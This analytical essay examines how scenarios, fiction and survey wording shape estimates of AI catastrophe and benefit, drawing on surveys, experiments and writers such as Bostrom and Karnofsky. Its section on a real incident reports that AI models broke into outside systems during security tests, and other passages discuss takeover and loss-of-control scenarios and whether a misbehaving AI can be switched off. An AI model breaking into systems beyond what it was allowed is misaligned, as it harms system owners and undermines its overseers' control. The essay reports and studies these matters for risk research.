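Tetlock could see the error because he made the experts give numbers, which planners usually leave out. In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, criticised the common practice of projecting energy use and carbon dioxide emissions decades ahead by writing a few detailed storylines without saying how probable each one was. They argued that this was more likely to make people overconfident than to widen their view. Detail makes a storyline seem more probable, and it also makes it harder to think of other ways to reach the same result. For example, emissions could double because of population growth, cheap coal, slow progress in solar power, or many combinations of these, but someone who has read one storyline will tend to think of only one.

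Planners reply that scenarios are for preparation, not forecasting. *The current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of techniques, says that because the future is uncertain, people must prepare for several plausible futures, not only the one they expect. On this view, a scenario is like a fire drill that assumes a fire on the third floor, which is useful even though a real fire would probably start somewhere else.

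The reply fairly defends the purpose of scenario planning, but it doesn't help someone who has to divide a budget. A government with one scenario about an AI-engineered pandemic and another about mass unemployment must decide how much to spend preparing for each, which depends partly on how likely each one is. If the planners give no probabilities, officials will have to supply their own, perhaps based on how convincing each story seems.

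*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, describes how policymakers misread scenarios about AI and other new technologies. Montgomery and Nelson argue from earlier research and historical cases and did not observe policymakers, so their paper is weaker evidence than the experiments.

They see a good reason to set probabilities aside at first, because people tend to round small risks down to zero. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. But Montgomery and Nelson argue that leaving out probabilities doesn't stop policymakers from treating some scenarios as more likely than others, and that policymakers may fix on one scenario even when they have several. An agency's request for a study of one scenario can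 itself make that future look more likely. Frightening stories can also make people neglect probability altogether, which Montgomery and Nelson expect to be a particular problem with AI doomsday scenarios.

In one of their examples, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for a surprise attack encourages a country to keep its missiles ready to launch within minutes, which makes an accidental war more likely. A badly chosen scenario can therefore change the real danger as well as people's estimates of it.

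Other exercises have worked better. In the 2001 exercise Dark Winter, American officials responded to an imagined smallpox attack. It showed that hospitals lacked spare capacity and that state and federal governments would come into conflict. Those lessons apply to many kinds of outbreak, so they were useful regardless of how likely that attack was.

Montgomery and Nelson advise scenario writers to change as little as possible about the world, and to avoid assuming breakthroughs or machine learning methods that don't yet exist. This should keep scenarios from becoming fanciful, but over ten or twenty years it would also rule out every new invention in the field. That could make a planner underestimate both the dangers and the benefits of AI.

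### Testing AI policies against scenarios

Organisations that study AI risk now use tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, AI companies or sometimes AI systems and decide, turn by turn, what to do. The AI Futures Project drew on such exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*. It has also called for "scenario scrutiny", which means writing a concrete story in which a proposed policy takes effect and checking whether the policy would work.

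Detail usually makes a plan seem more likely to work, but in this use of scenarios it helps the writer look for steps that might fail. Suppose a policy says that companies will stop training an AI system if it shows a dangerous ability. Someone writing the story has to decide who notices the ability, who orders the halt, and what a rival company does that month, and each of these details may reveal a weak step.

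In replies to readers on its blog, the AI Futures Project said it counts it against a plan if the plan works only when at least one major government or company acts strongly against its own incentives, though there may be good reasons to expect such behavior. One reader objected that checking incentives isn't enough, because scenarios also assume who has the authority to pause AI development or enforce an agreement. A story in which a regulator stops a dangerous project is useless as a test if no regulator has the power to do so.

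A test of this kind doesn't depend on how probable the scenario is, because a policy's failure in any plausible future shows its designers a weakness. Probability does matter when choosing between policies. An emergency power to shut down data centres might work well against a sudden takeover but do little about a gradual loss of control, so its value depends on how likely each is. A group that has tested the power only against takeover stories may overrate it.

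Giving probabilities doesn't prevent readers from misunderstanding a scenario either. In the same discussion, one commenter said that *AI 2027* had told everyone there were only a year or two left. One author, whose own median was 2028, replied that the team had published probabilities spread over several years, and that their median dates for AI as capable as people were later than 2027. A few blog comments can't show how common this misreading was, but research on stories and statistics suggests that readers may remember the story and forget the probabilities.

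The experiments on scenario planning covered subjects other than AI, so they don't show how much an afternoon spent playing out an AI takeover changes players' estimates of its likelihood. To find out, an organiser could ask players how likely they think each ending is before the game, just after it and a month later. The organiser could also randomly assign some players to a game that ends well, because people who join AI exercises may already worry more than most. If both groups became more confident in the ending they had played, the game probably influenced them beyond what it taught them about AI.

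### Who writes the scenario, and how many there are

Scenarios seem to affect people's confidence differently when people write them themselves. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) noticed that, in earlier studies of people who considered more than one scenario, people became more confident in their forecasts when researchers supplied the scenarios and less confident when they had to write their own. Newby-Clark and colleagues suggested that people might find their own alternatives more plausible and relevant. Scenarios affected accuracy less consistently, improving it in one study, reducing it in another and making no difference in others.

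Their own experiments show a limit to this advantage. They asked students to write a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario of how they would finish an assignment, and then to predict when they would really finish it. The worst-case scenarios mentioned about six problems on average, and the realistic ones fewer than one. But students who had written the worst case predicted about the same finishing time as the others. On average, the students expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline and finished almost exactly on it. Although none expected to miss the deadline, 20% did.

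In a later experiment, people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting when someone else would finish. If developers at AI companies treat their own systems as the students treated their assignments, describing how a project could go wrong may barely change their estimates. An outsider reading the same description might become more worried.

The effect of considering several scenarios depends largely on what people have to do with them. The transport experts' average confidence stayed the same when they considered several scenarios and then gave an overall recommendation. Tetlock's experts had to give each specific possibility its own probability, and their totals rose far above 100%. Separate estimates therefore need a check that they add up, preferably against an estimate made before the exercise, because rescaling can leave the inflated outcomes too high.

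Some evidence suggests that training can help people use scenarios without this error. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training before they forecast world events. Some spent about 45 minutes learning to imagine more futures, use decision trees, and avoid predicting too much change or giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Over the first year, they were more accurate than people without training, but less accurate than people trained in probability.

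The gains from training were small. Mellers and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Among people who worked alone, first-week forecasts averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, the scenario-trained and untrained groups both averaged 0.40. It is also unclear from the design whether imagining more futures helped or whether the warnings in the training produced the whole gain. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, and forecasts about AI over decades may benefit less.

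The evidence suggests that scenarios are most likely to broaden judgment when people write several of their own, start with too narrow a view, and check that their probabilities add up. Scenarios are most likely to make a future seem too probable when people receive one finished story, or when they divide that future into many branches without dividing its alternatives. The AI futures that seem too likely would then be the ones described in more detail.

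## Surveys and experiments on AI risk estimates

Few of the experiments described so far were about AI. Some researchers have asked people for their views on AI risk before and after they read, heard or imagined something, and others have asked different groups the same question in different ways. If ease of imagining distorts estimates of AI catastrophe, these studies are the most likely to show it.

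### Before and after an argument

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The polls covered about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, would be to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated it and estimated the likelihood again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 points on average, a small change relative to the average estimate of about 24%.

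Some of that rise may have had nothing to do with the arguments. One of the eleven was a dummy, which AI Impacts presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its text was only about how AI might contribute a lot to music production. The dummy did better than two of the real arguments at raising estimates, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One participant rated an argument four out of five for being compelling and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

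In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who answered, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. The counterarguments may have been good, or people may have been influenced by whatever they had just been thinking about.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people with bad aims, dangerous tools and the speed of change. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent raised estimates less. This would fit the idea that people find it easier to picture people misusing a technology than the technology acting for itself. But only about 45 people read each argument in the main poll, so the ranking could easily change if the poll were repeated. The least effective argument was that experts give human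 extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%. One reader of the results suggested that people who had started with a higher estimate lowered it towards the experts' figure.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found a larger rise. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered an anonymous poll both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

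The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The averages are rough because people chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. A change from 59% to 61% would count as a 20-point rise, while a change from 41% to 59% would not count at all.

Estimates rose more among people less familiar with the subject, by an average of 12 points among the 15 who had heard a little about it, 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount, and three among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Familiarity had no clear connection with people's estimates before the talk, but afterwards the less familiar people gave higher ones.

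Newcomers had the most to learn from Soares, so their larger rise could be reasonable. But they also had the fewest other ideas about AI to compete with his, which in the model of Bordalo and colleagues makes a new story more likely to come to mind. The pattern fits both explanations. People who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares treat as a sign that they had genuinely updated their beliefs. But people can become more confident without learning anything. In the experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, people became more confident in their forecasts after reading any scenario.

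The study had no control group, and one of its authors was the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after an hour with him. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and half of them already put the risk at 40–60% or higher, so the result may not apply to people who would not attend such an event.

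Severin Field compared a vivid scenario with drier writing in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Each person read one of four randomly assigned texts. The vivid one came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an emotional account of the near future of AI. The others were an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, an essay by Bill Joy mostly about the dangers of other technologies, and a *Wired* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Before and after reading, people rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated.

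In Field's study, concern rose slightly after the reading, possibly by chance, and the vivid scenario had about the same effect as the other texts. This is weak evidence that vividness doesn't matter. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and groups that small will usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. Recalling identity theft raised people's estimates of cyberattacks by only 0.15. Specialists may also resist stories. When Field asked what was implausible or problematic about the reading, one person complained that it offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

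The same survey offers weak evidence that people judge unfamiliar dangers less likely. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it. Someone who has never heard why an off switch might fail may find the failure hard to picture. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about supervising it, so the difference doesn't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first.

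### Imagining a crisis or a date

A pilot experiment with 42 members of an online chat group was closer to the classic studies of imagining. About half of them, chosen at random, were asked to imagine being the president of the United States. In the scenario, a Chinese AI system has begun to improve itself rapidly, China plans to give it control of the military within days or weeks, and the president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike. 38% of participants said they would order the strike.

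Everyone then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China in the next 100 years. The group that had imagined the crisis gave higher estimates for all four:

| Event in the next 100 years | No scenario | Imagined crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
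| Mutual and robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

A difference this large across the four questions would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The crisis was invented, so it gave nobody new information about China or AI, but people who had imagined a step towards war became more hopeful about cooperation. Perhaps picturing the danger helped them see why both governments would want an agreement. If so, a frightening scenario can raise estimates of a good outcome as well as a bad one. Alternatively, the scenario may have led people to give higher numbers whatever the question. The results can't rule that out, because the experimenter didn't ask about any outcome that should have seemed less likely after the crisis.

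Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to read a message saying that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary of the experiment by the University of California, Merced, where Menon works, people who read about an earlier date were slightly more worried, but their views on government safety nets barely changed.

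An event next year is probably easier to picture than one in 2060, but the date is also relevant information. A 50-year-old worker has good reason to worry more about losing a job in 2026 than in 2060, when most people who are 50 now will have retired. The experiment also measured worry about jobs rather than estimates of catastrophe, so it provides little evidence about how nearness affects those estimates.

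### What else changed in each study

None of these five studies isolated the effect of ease of imagining, which would require giving all participants the same facts and reasons and changing only how easily they could picture the outcome.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What else could have moved people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Which argument people read | Its reasons, and answering the same question twice |
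| Kestin and Soares | Nothing; everyone attended the same event | The arguments, the speaker's authority and social pressure |
| Field | Which text people read | Different authors, subjects and reasons |
| Imagined crisis | Whether people imagined a crisis first | A reminder of why governments might cooperate |
| Menon and Zhang | The date of job losses | The date itself, which matters to people's own prospects |

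The crisis experiment comes closest to testing this, because its scenario was fictional and the researcher assigned it at random, but it was very small and didn't ask about catastrophe. A better test could borrow from the experiment in which students imagined catching a disease with familiar or unfamiliar symptoms. One group would read about an AI catastrophe, described using either familiar companies and everyday software or abstract terms, with the same causes and steps in both versions. Another group would read about a good outcome described in the same two ways. If the familiar versions raised estimates of both outcomes, ease of imagining would be the most likely reason.

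### Adding a cause to the question

Survey questions can also make a catastrophe easier to picture. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question about extinction. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it. The second event is narrower because it excludes catastrophes that people cause with AI they can control, so it should have received lower estimates.

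Researchers gave higher estimates on the narrow question, which named a cause of the catastrophe, than on the broad one. The median was 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrow one, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% was 47% and 51%, respectively. The forecasters in Istanbul also gave the more detailed event the higher probability. Naming a cause may have reminded researchers of a way for the catastrophe to happen.

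The doubled median overstates the difference. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their answers. With 1,321 people answering the broad question and 661 the narrow one, a gap of four percentage points or more would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. A third version added a deadline of 100 years to the broad question, and 41% of its respondents gave at least 10%. A deadline can only make an event less likely, so the answers changed in the right direction.

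All the researchers also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The average for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the broad extinction question, and 38% of people gave it at least 10%. Yet "extremely bad" seems to cover everything in the broad question, and the researchers were told to assume that such AI would exist, which should have raised their answers. Support theory could explain the lower average, because naming four other outcomes gave people reasons to think of them and assign them part of the total. Both medians were 5%, so much of the gap must come from people who gave high answers.

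Estimates of when AI will match people also depended on the wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. Before the question about occupations, the survey asked researchers when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have made obstacles easier to picture. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, and only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption.

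Another of the paper's results is consistent with the studies of repeated imagining. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. The difference could also arise because thinking longer improves a forecast, or because worried people think about AI more. The paper's tables are inconsistent about how strong the link is. In one, 71% of the people who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. In another, the median was 5% both for people who had thought more and for people who had thought less.

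The researchers also rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information, such as fake videos, ranked highest, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Scenarios in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful ranked near the bottom. People can easily picture a fake video because they have seen one, but having seen one is also good evidence that fake videos are a real problem. Concern depends on both how likely an event is and how bad it would be.

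### Percentages and odds

Changing the format of the answer made a much larger difference than these. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 912 American college graduates gave human extinction by 2100 a median chance of 5%, and extinction caused by AI a median of 2%. The institute then asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", and gave them ten examples, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

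Grace and colleagues cite this as an extreme example of how much seemingly unimportant wording can matter. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. People usually see percentages used for events such as elections, where chances run from about 5% to 95%, and odds such as 1 in a million used for lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write "1%" in one format and "1 in 10 million" in the other. The examples may have made tiny chances easier to picture, since few people have a feel for 1 in 10 million without a comparison.

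According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a 1 in 20 chance as riskier than a 5% chance. If "1 in 1,000" likewise sounds more alarming than "0.1%", someone who wants to convey "very unlikely" will need to give a lower probability in the "1 in X" format than as a percentage.

Smaller changes of format also affect estimates. In the polls by AI Impacts, people gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because buttons marked "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. People also changed their estimates more often with a slider, possibly because they couldn't find the same point on it again.

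Surveys therefore report very different levels of concern, and the differences depend as much on the questions as on the people answering them. The superforecasters in the table are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment by AI, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% |
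| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.38% |
| American college graduates, in percent | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 2% |
| American college graduates, as 1 in X | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
| Americans polled by AI Impacts | Extinction or substantial disempowerment, if very advanced AI arrives | 11% |
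| Harvard audience, before the talk | Extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies go unimpeded | 40–60% |

In an earlier survey, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that the American public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI before 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

The talk at Harvard multiplied the odds that the average attendee gave to catastrophe by about 1.3. The arguments from AI Impacts multiplied the odds by about 1.1, and the change of format multiplied them by less than a hundred-thousandth. The effect of a talk or a scenario can still matter, and researchers can measure it by asking the same question in the same format each time. But an estimate from a single format is weak evidence of what a member of the public believes. A median of 2% or 15% can't show that vivid stories have pushed the public's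 estimates too high, because another format gives a figure that looks absurdly low.

Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to format, as an employee of the institute argued, because many have already thought about their estimates and are used to small probabilities. But even if the effect on experts were a thousand times smaller, it would still turn a 3% estimate into about 1 in 20,000. Nobody had measured the effect on experts when the institute reported the result. The most direct test would be to give some experts the lightning and presidency examples as percentages and others the same examples as odds.

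### Three described futures

In November 2025 the institute became involved in a dispute about descriptions of AI progress. Its regular survey, LEAP, includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with good forecasting records. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked LEAP members what share of the panel would choose each description when 2030 came. The average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose slow progress and 23% to choose rapid progress.

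A critic on a discussion forum objected that even the survey's slow future was ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, write songs as good as a record label's, and use a robot to make coffee in some modern homes. The survey offered no option for less progress, so the critic thought the question was likely to make people expect too much. The critic cited the gap between estimates given as percentages and those given as odds as proof that wording can matter enormously.

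One of the report's authors replied that people had to choose the future that *best matched* 2030, so anyone who expected very little progress could still choose slow. The instructions also allowed reasonable disagreement about what slow progress means, and some respondents thought the slow future had already arrived. The author added that a longer list of futures would have made the survey more tiring, which can make answers worse, and that other questions in LEAP allowed very low answers. Another defender of the survey argued that the experts gave the slow future only 28%, so most of them evidently didn't see it as a high bar.

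The critic answered that this reasoning could be used to excuse any result. If the experts had given the slow future 95%, someone could have said that the wording hadn't misled them. The objection is fair, because only a second version of the question could show how much the wording mattered. The fault-tree experiments suggest that the wording may have mattered, because people tend to overlook what a list leaves out, and LEAP's list had no separate option for a future in which AI hardly improves. But all three futures had detailed descriptions, so detail alone wouldn't favour the rapid one.

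The critic correctly identified a different problem, which was that LEAP had asked what share of the panel would choose each future, but the report had presented the answers as the probability of each future. Suppose an expert is 51% sure that AI will advance so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and 49% sure that it will hardly advance and everyone chooses "slow". The expert's best guess of the share choosing "rapid" could be 100%, 51% or something else, depending on how they read the question. One participating forecaster had also misread the question. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that 2030 most closely matched rapid progress.

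LEAP still uses such descriptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on an April and May 2026 survey that asked respondents when they expected a "rapid AI progress" scenario to arrive. This question doesn't make people choose among three scenarios, but a detailed description could still make the scenario seem nearer than a short one would.

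### After a real incident

Kestin and Soares ran their poll a few months before July 2026, when Anthropic and other AI companies began disclosing that their models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Such incidents make it much easier to picture an AI system escaping its makers' control. If estimates of the chance of catastrophe rose afterwards, that would not in itself be a bias, because the incidents are also evidence about the risk.

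Whether the rise is justified depends on how much more likely the incident was if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. Someone who starts at 5% and thinks such break-ins are twice as likely if catastrophe is coming should raise their estimate to about 9.5%, because the odds go from 5:95 to 10:95. To justify a rise from 5% to 30%, the break-ins would have to be about eight times as likely. Someone who had expected break-ins in either case should not change their estimate.

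The public's estimates could also rise too little. People who thought AI could do only what its makers had planned should probably have changed their minds a good deal, but some may have dismissed the incidents as only tests.

Greater attention to AI doesn't always raise estimates of catastrophe. AI researchers were surveyed in 2022 and again in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and two widely signed public letters about AI's dangers. Between the surveys, their forecast for AI that can do every task better than people moved 13 years earlier. But their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the average fell from 14% to 9%. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, although researchers from the two conferences covered in 2022 gave much the same answers as the rest. Members of the public, who know less about AI, might react differently.

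A poll could separate the effect of evidence from the effect of ease of imagining if it followed the same people and kept the wording and answer format the same. A tenth report of the same break-in adds almost no information to the first, so if estimates kept rising with each report, the later rises would be hard to justify by the evidence. It would also be hard to justify a larger rise among people who had seen a dramatic reconstruction than among people who had read a plain summary of the same facts, or a fall back to the old level a few months later if nothing had made catastrophe less likely in the meantime.

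## Fiction, utopian writing and estimates of AI's benefits

Many of people's ideas about AI's future come from films and novels, which show things going wrong more often than going well. Most people had watched a machine escape its makers' control in a film long before any company disclosed a real break-in. If people judge how likely a future is by how easily they can picture it, these stories could make disasters seem more likely than they are and benefits less likely.

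### Good-story bias

Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from television, cinema and novels, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because those futures feel familiar. He asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and without successors. He thought this might be much more probable than human heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it would be no fun to watch. Because few films show this ending, it comes to seem far-fetched.

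Bostrom argued that the stories people watch and read lead them to overrate exciting possibilities. Kahneman and Tversky similarly predicted that people overrate outcomes with dramatic turning points, but they attributed this to the way people construct scenarios. Bostrom recommended raising estimates of dull possibilities and lowering estimates of exciting ones. He expected this to shift probability towards the disasters that are hardest to turn into a story, and possibly to raise the total chance of disaster.

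Films about robot wars can raise or lower a viewer's estimate of the risk of losing to AI, because they usually show a rescue as well as a danger. Someone who has seen many of them might put the chance of an AI uprising at 10% and the chance that people would win at 80%, which makes the chance of losing 2%. If the films had inflated both figures and the right ones were 5% and 40%, the chance of losing would be 5% × 60%, or 3%, so the viewer's estimate would be too low. If the right figure for winning were 70%, the chance of losing would be 1.5%, and the estimate would be too high.

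Bostrom was comparing disasters, so he didn't discuss dull successes, but the same remedy should apply to them. AI might spread through offices and hospitals as electric motors spread through factories, and do a lot of good without making an exciting story. A forecaster who lowers the probability of robot wars has to decide how much of the difference to give to undramatic extinction and how much to undramatic improvement, and knowing about good-story bias doesn't help with that decision.

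Bostrom presented the bias as a supposition and called the data on how people estimate risks ambiguous. He also warned that even firm evidence about how people estimate personal risks might not apply to the risk of humanity ending.

### What stories about AI contain

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction from the English-speaking West for their 2019 paper, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They sorted the works into four categories of hope and matched each hope with a fear that grows out of it.

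| Hope | Fear | How the hope turns into the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Inhumanity | People who use machines to live longer stop being themselves |
| Ease | Obsolescence | Machines that free people from work leave them with nothing to do |
| Gratification | Alienation | Machines that satisfy every desire replace friends and lovers |
| Dominance | Uprising | Machines that give their owners power take it for themselves |

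Dihal has since explained in a lecture that the hopes are unstable because people want machines with humanlike qualities, and such machines could also choose not to do what people want. A robot that can comfort a dying patient as well as a good nurse might also decide to leave. This complicates the idea that fiction favours disaster, because a story about a rebellious servant also helps its audience picture a capable one.

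A catalogue of plots can't show what audiences believe. *Scary Robots* offers better evidence, from a survey that presented the four hopes and four fears to the British public as eight claims about AI. The researchers first asked people who had heard of AI to describe it as they would to a friend, and about a quarter of the public thought it meant robots. They then gave people a definition that didn't mention robots and asked how they felt about each claim. People were more excited than worried by only two claims, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life. They were more worried than excited by the other two hopes, about gratification and dominance, and by all four fears.

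Films may have led people to think of robots, but the survey can't show whether films also caused the worry. To test that, researchers would have to compare people who had and hadn't seen a particular film, or the same people before and after seeing it. They have done this with *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which climate change brings on a sudden ice age. Anthony Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen it were more worried about climate change than those who hadn't, and thought several effects of climate change on the United States more likely. Thomas Lowe and colleagues, however, found that the film made British cinemagoers more worried but less inclined to think that climate change would cause extreme events.

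Viewers in both studies were more worried, but their estimates of likelihood were higher in one and lower in the other. The British viewers had trouble separating the film's science from its fiction, and may have started to doubt claims that sounded like its plot. The American viewers may already have been more worried about climate change when they chose to see the film, which would weaken that study's comparison. A film about an AI takeover could similarly frighten its audience while making a takeover seem like something that happens only in films.

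### Why good futures are hard to picture

Films about good futures could in principle raise estimates of AI's benefits in the same way. But writers have described ideal societies for centuries, and readers have rarely wanted to live in them. Some writers attribute this to the nature of happiness, and others to the limits of what an author can describe.

George Orwell took the first view in his 1943 essay *Can Socialists Be Happy?* He thought that people can picture happiness only as relief from something. The poor Cratchit family's Christmas in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* is convincing, he argued, because it comes once a year, while every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache, who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. On this view, readers can easily want a future in which AI has ended disease and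 drudgery, and imagine the relief, but they struggle to picture the years that follow.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, agreed that utopias sound dull because they lack conflict. People get much of their satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, and much of their friendship from facing them together or joking about them. Karnofsky thought utopias also sound homogeneous, because an author who describes daily life in detail has to choose particular activities, which will suit only a small share of readers. One author's tastes begin to look like the rules of a totalitarian state when they apply to everybody. Utopias also sound alien, because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily name, and an invented world will lack some of them. Karnofsky added that a description of today's world would probably have horrified most people a thousand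 years ago.

Karnofsky illustrated this with *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day, choose their own jobs, eat well and spend their free time on art, chess and tennis. Each of these sounded to him like an improvement, but when he pictured the whole community, he imagined fake smiles and people afraid to complain. It seemed worse to him when he learned that the community raises children communally and forbids personal thanks.

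Karnofsky imagined *Walden Two* vividly and disliked it. A future can be easy to picture and still seem bad, so hard-to-imagine futures and unattractive ones need separate explanations. He also found that making a future more attractive can make it harder to picture. When he asked several hundred people online to rate descriptions of ideal worlds, no description averaged as much as 4 out of 5. In the best-rated world, people could do whatever they wanted if they didn't interfere with others, but the description left out what they would do all day. Karnofsky thought this kind of abstract utopia wasn't compelling because nobody could picture it.

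The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argued in *Actually possible* (2021) that concrete utopias tend to look like slightly altered versions of the present and underestimate how much people's capacities could change, while what he called sublime utopias, which stress how far a perfect future exceeds our understanding, can lose their substance and emotional appeal. He suggested starting from the best moments of one's own life and extrapolating. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) had taken a similar approach. In it, a possible future self writes to the reader, recalls such moments and says that life could be far better than any of them, but doesn't describe a specific scene from that better life.

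In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom looked at what people might lose if everything went right. Most people notice that machines that could do every job better than humans would end the need to work. But sufficiently advanced technology could also make it pointless to exercise for one's health, study to learn something, or do much of the work of raising children. People are attached to these efforts because the results depend on them. Someone who thinks this through may decide they would not choose a world in which AI had succeeded completely.

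The literary critic Fredric Jameson remarked that people find it easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism, and wondered if the cause was some weakness in our imaginations. One plausible explanation is that imagining the end of the world only requires taking things away, whereas imagining a new economic system means deciding who would own things, who would do the unpleasant work and how anyone would get paid. Good AI futures are hard to imagine for the same reason. If machines did most of the work, wages could no longer provide most people with an income, so anyone picturing a happy version would have to invent a replacement, a step that someone picturing a catastrophe can skip.

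None of these writers measured probabilities. Karnofsky's scores show how much people liked each world, and the others argued from literature and introspection. Disliking a world could still affect a forecast, because the estimated chance that AI "goes well" depends on what the forecaster counts as going well. A forecaster might think there is a 40% chance that machines will do nearly all work by 2060 and everyone will live in comfort. If they regard half the versions of that world as good, that scenario adds 20 points to their estimate of a good outcome. If an argument persuades them that three quarters are good, it adds 30. Their expectations about machines and incomes are the same and only their values have changed, so no calibration test could show that they were wrong to raise the estimate.

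Strangeness could also make a scenario seem less likely. People in the study by Stanley and colleagues judged alternatives to their own past partly by resemblance to what they knew. If people judge the distant future the same way, an alien utopia will seem unlikely, and so will an alien disaster such as the quiet extinction in Bostrom's example.
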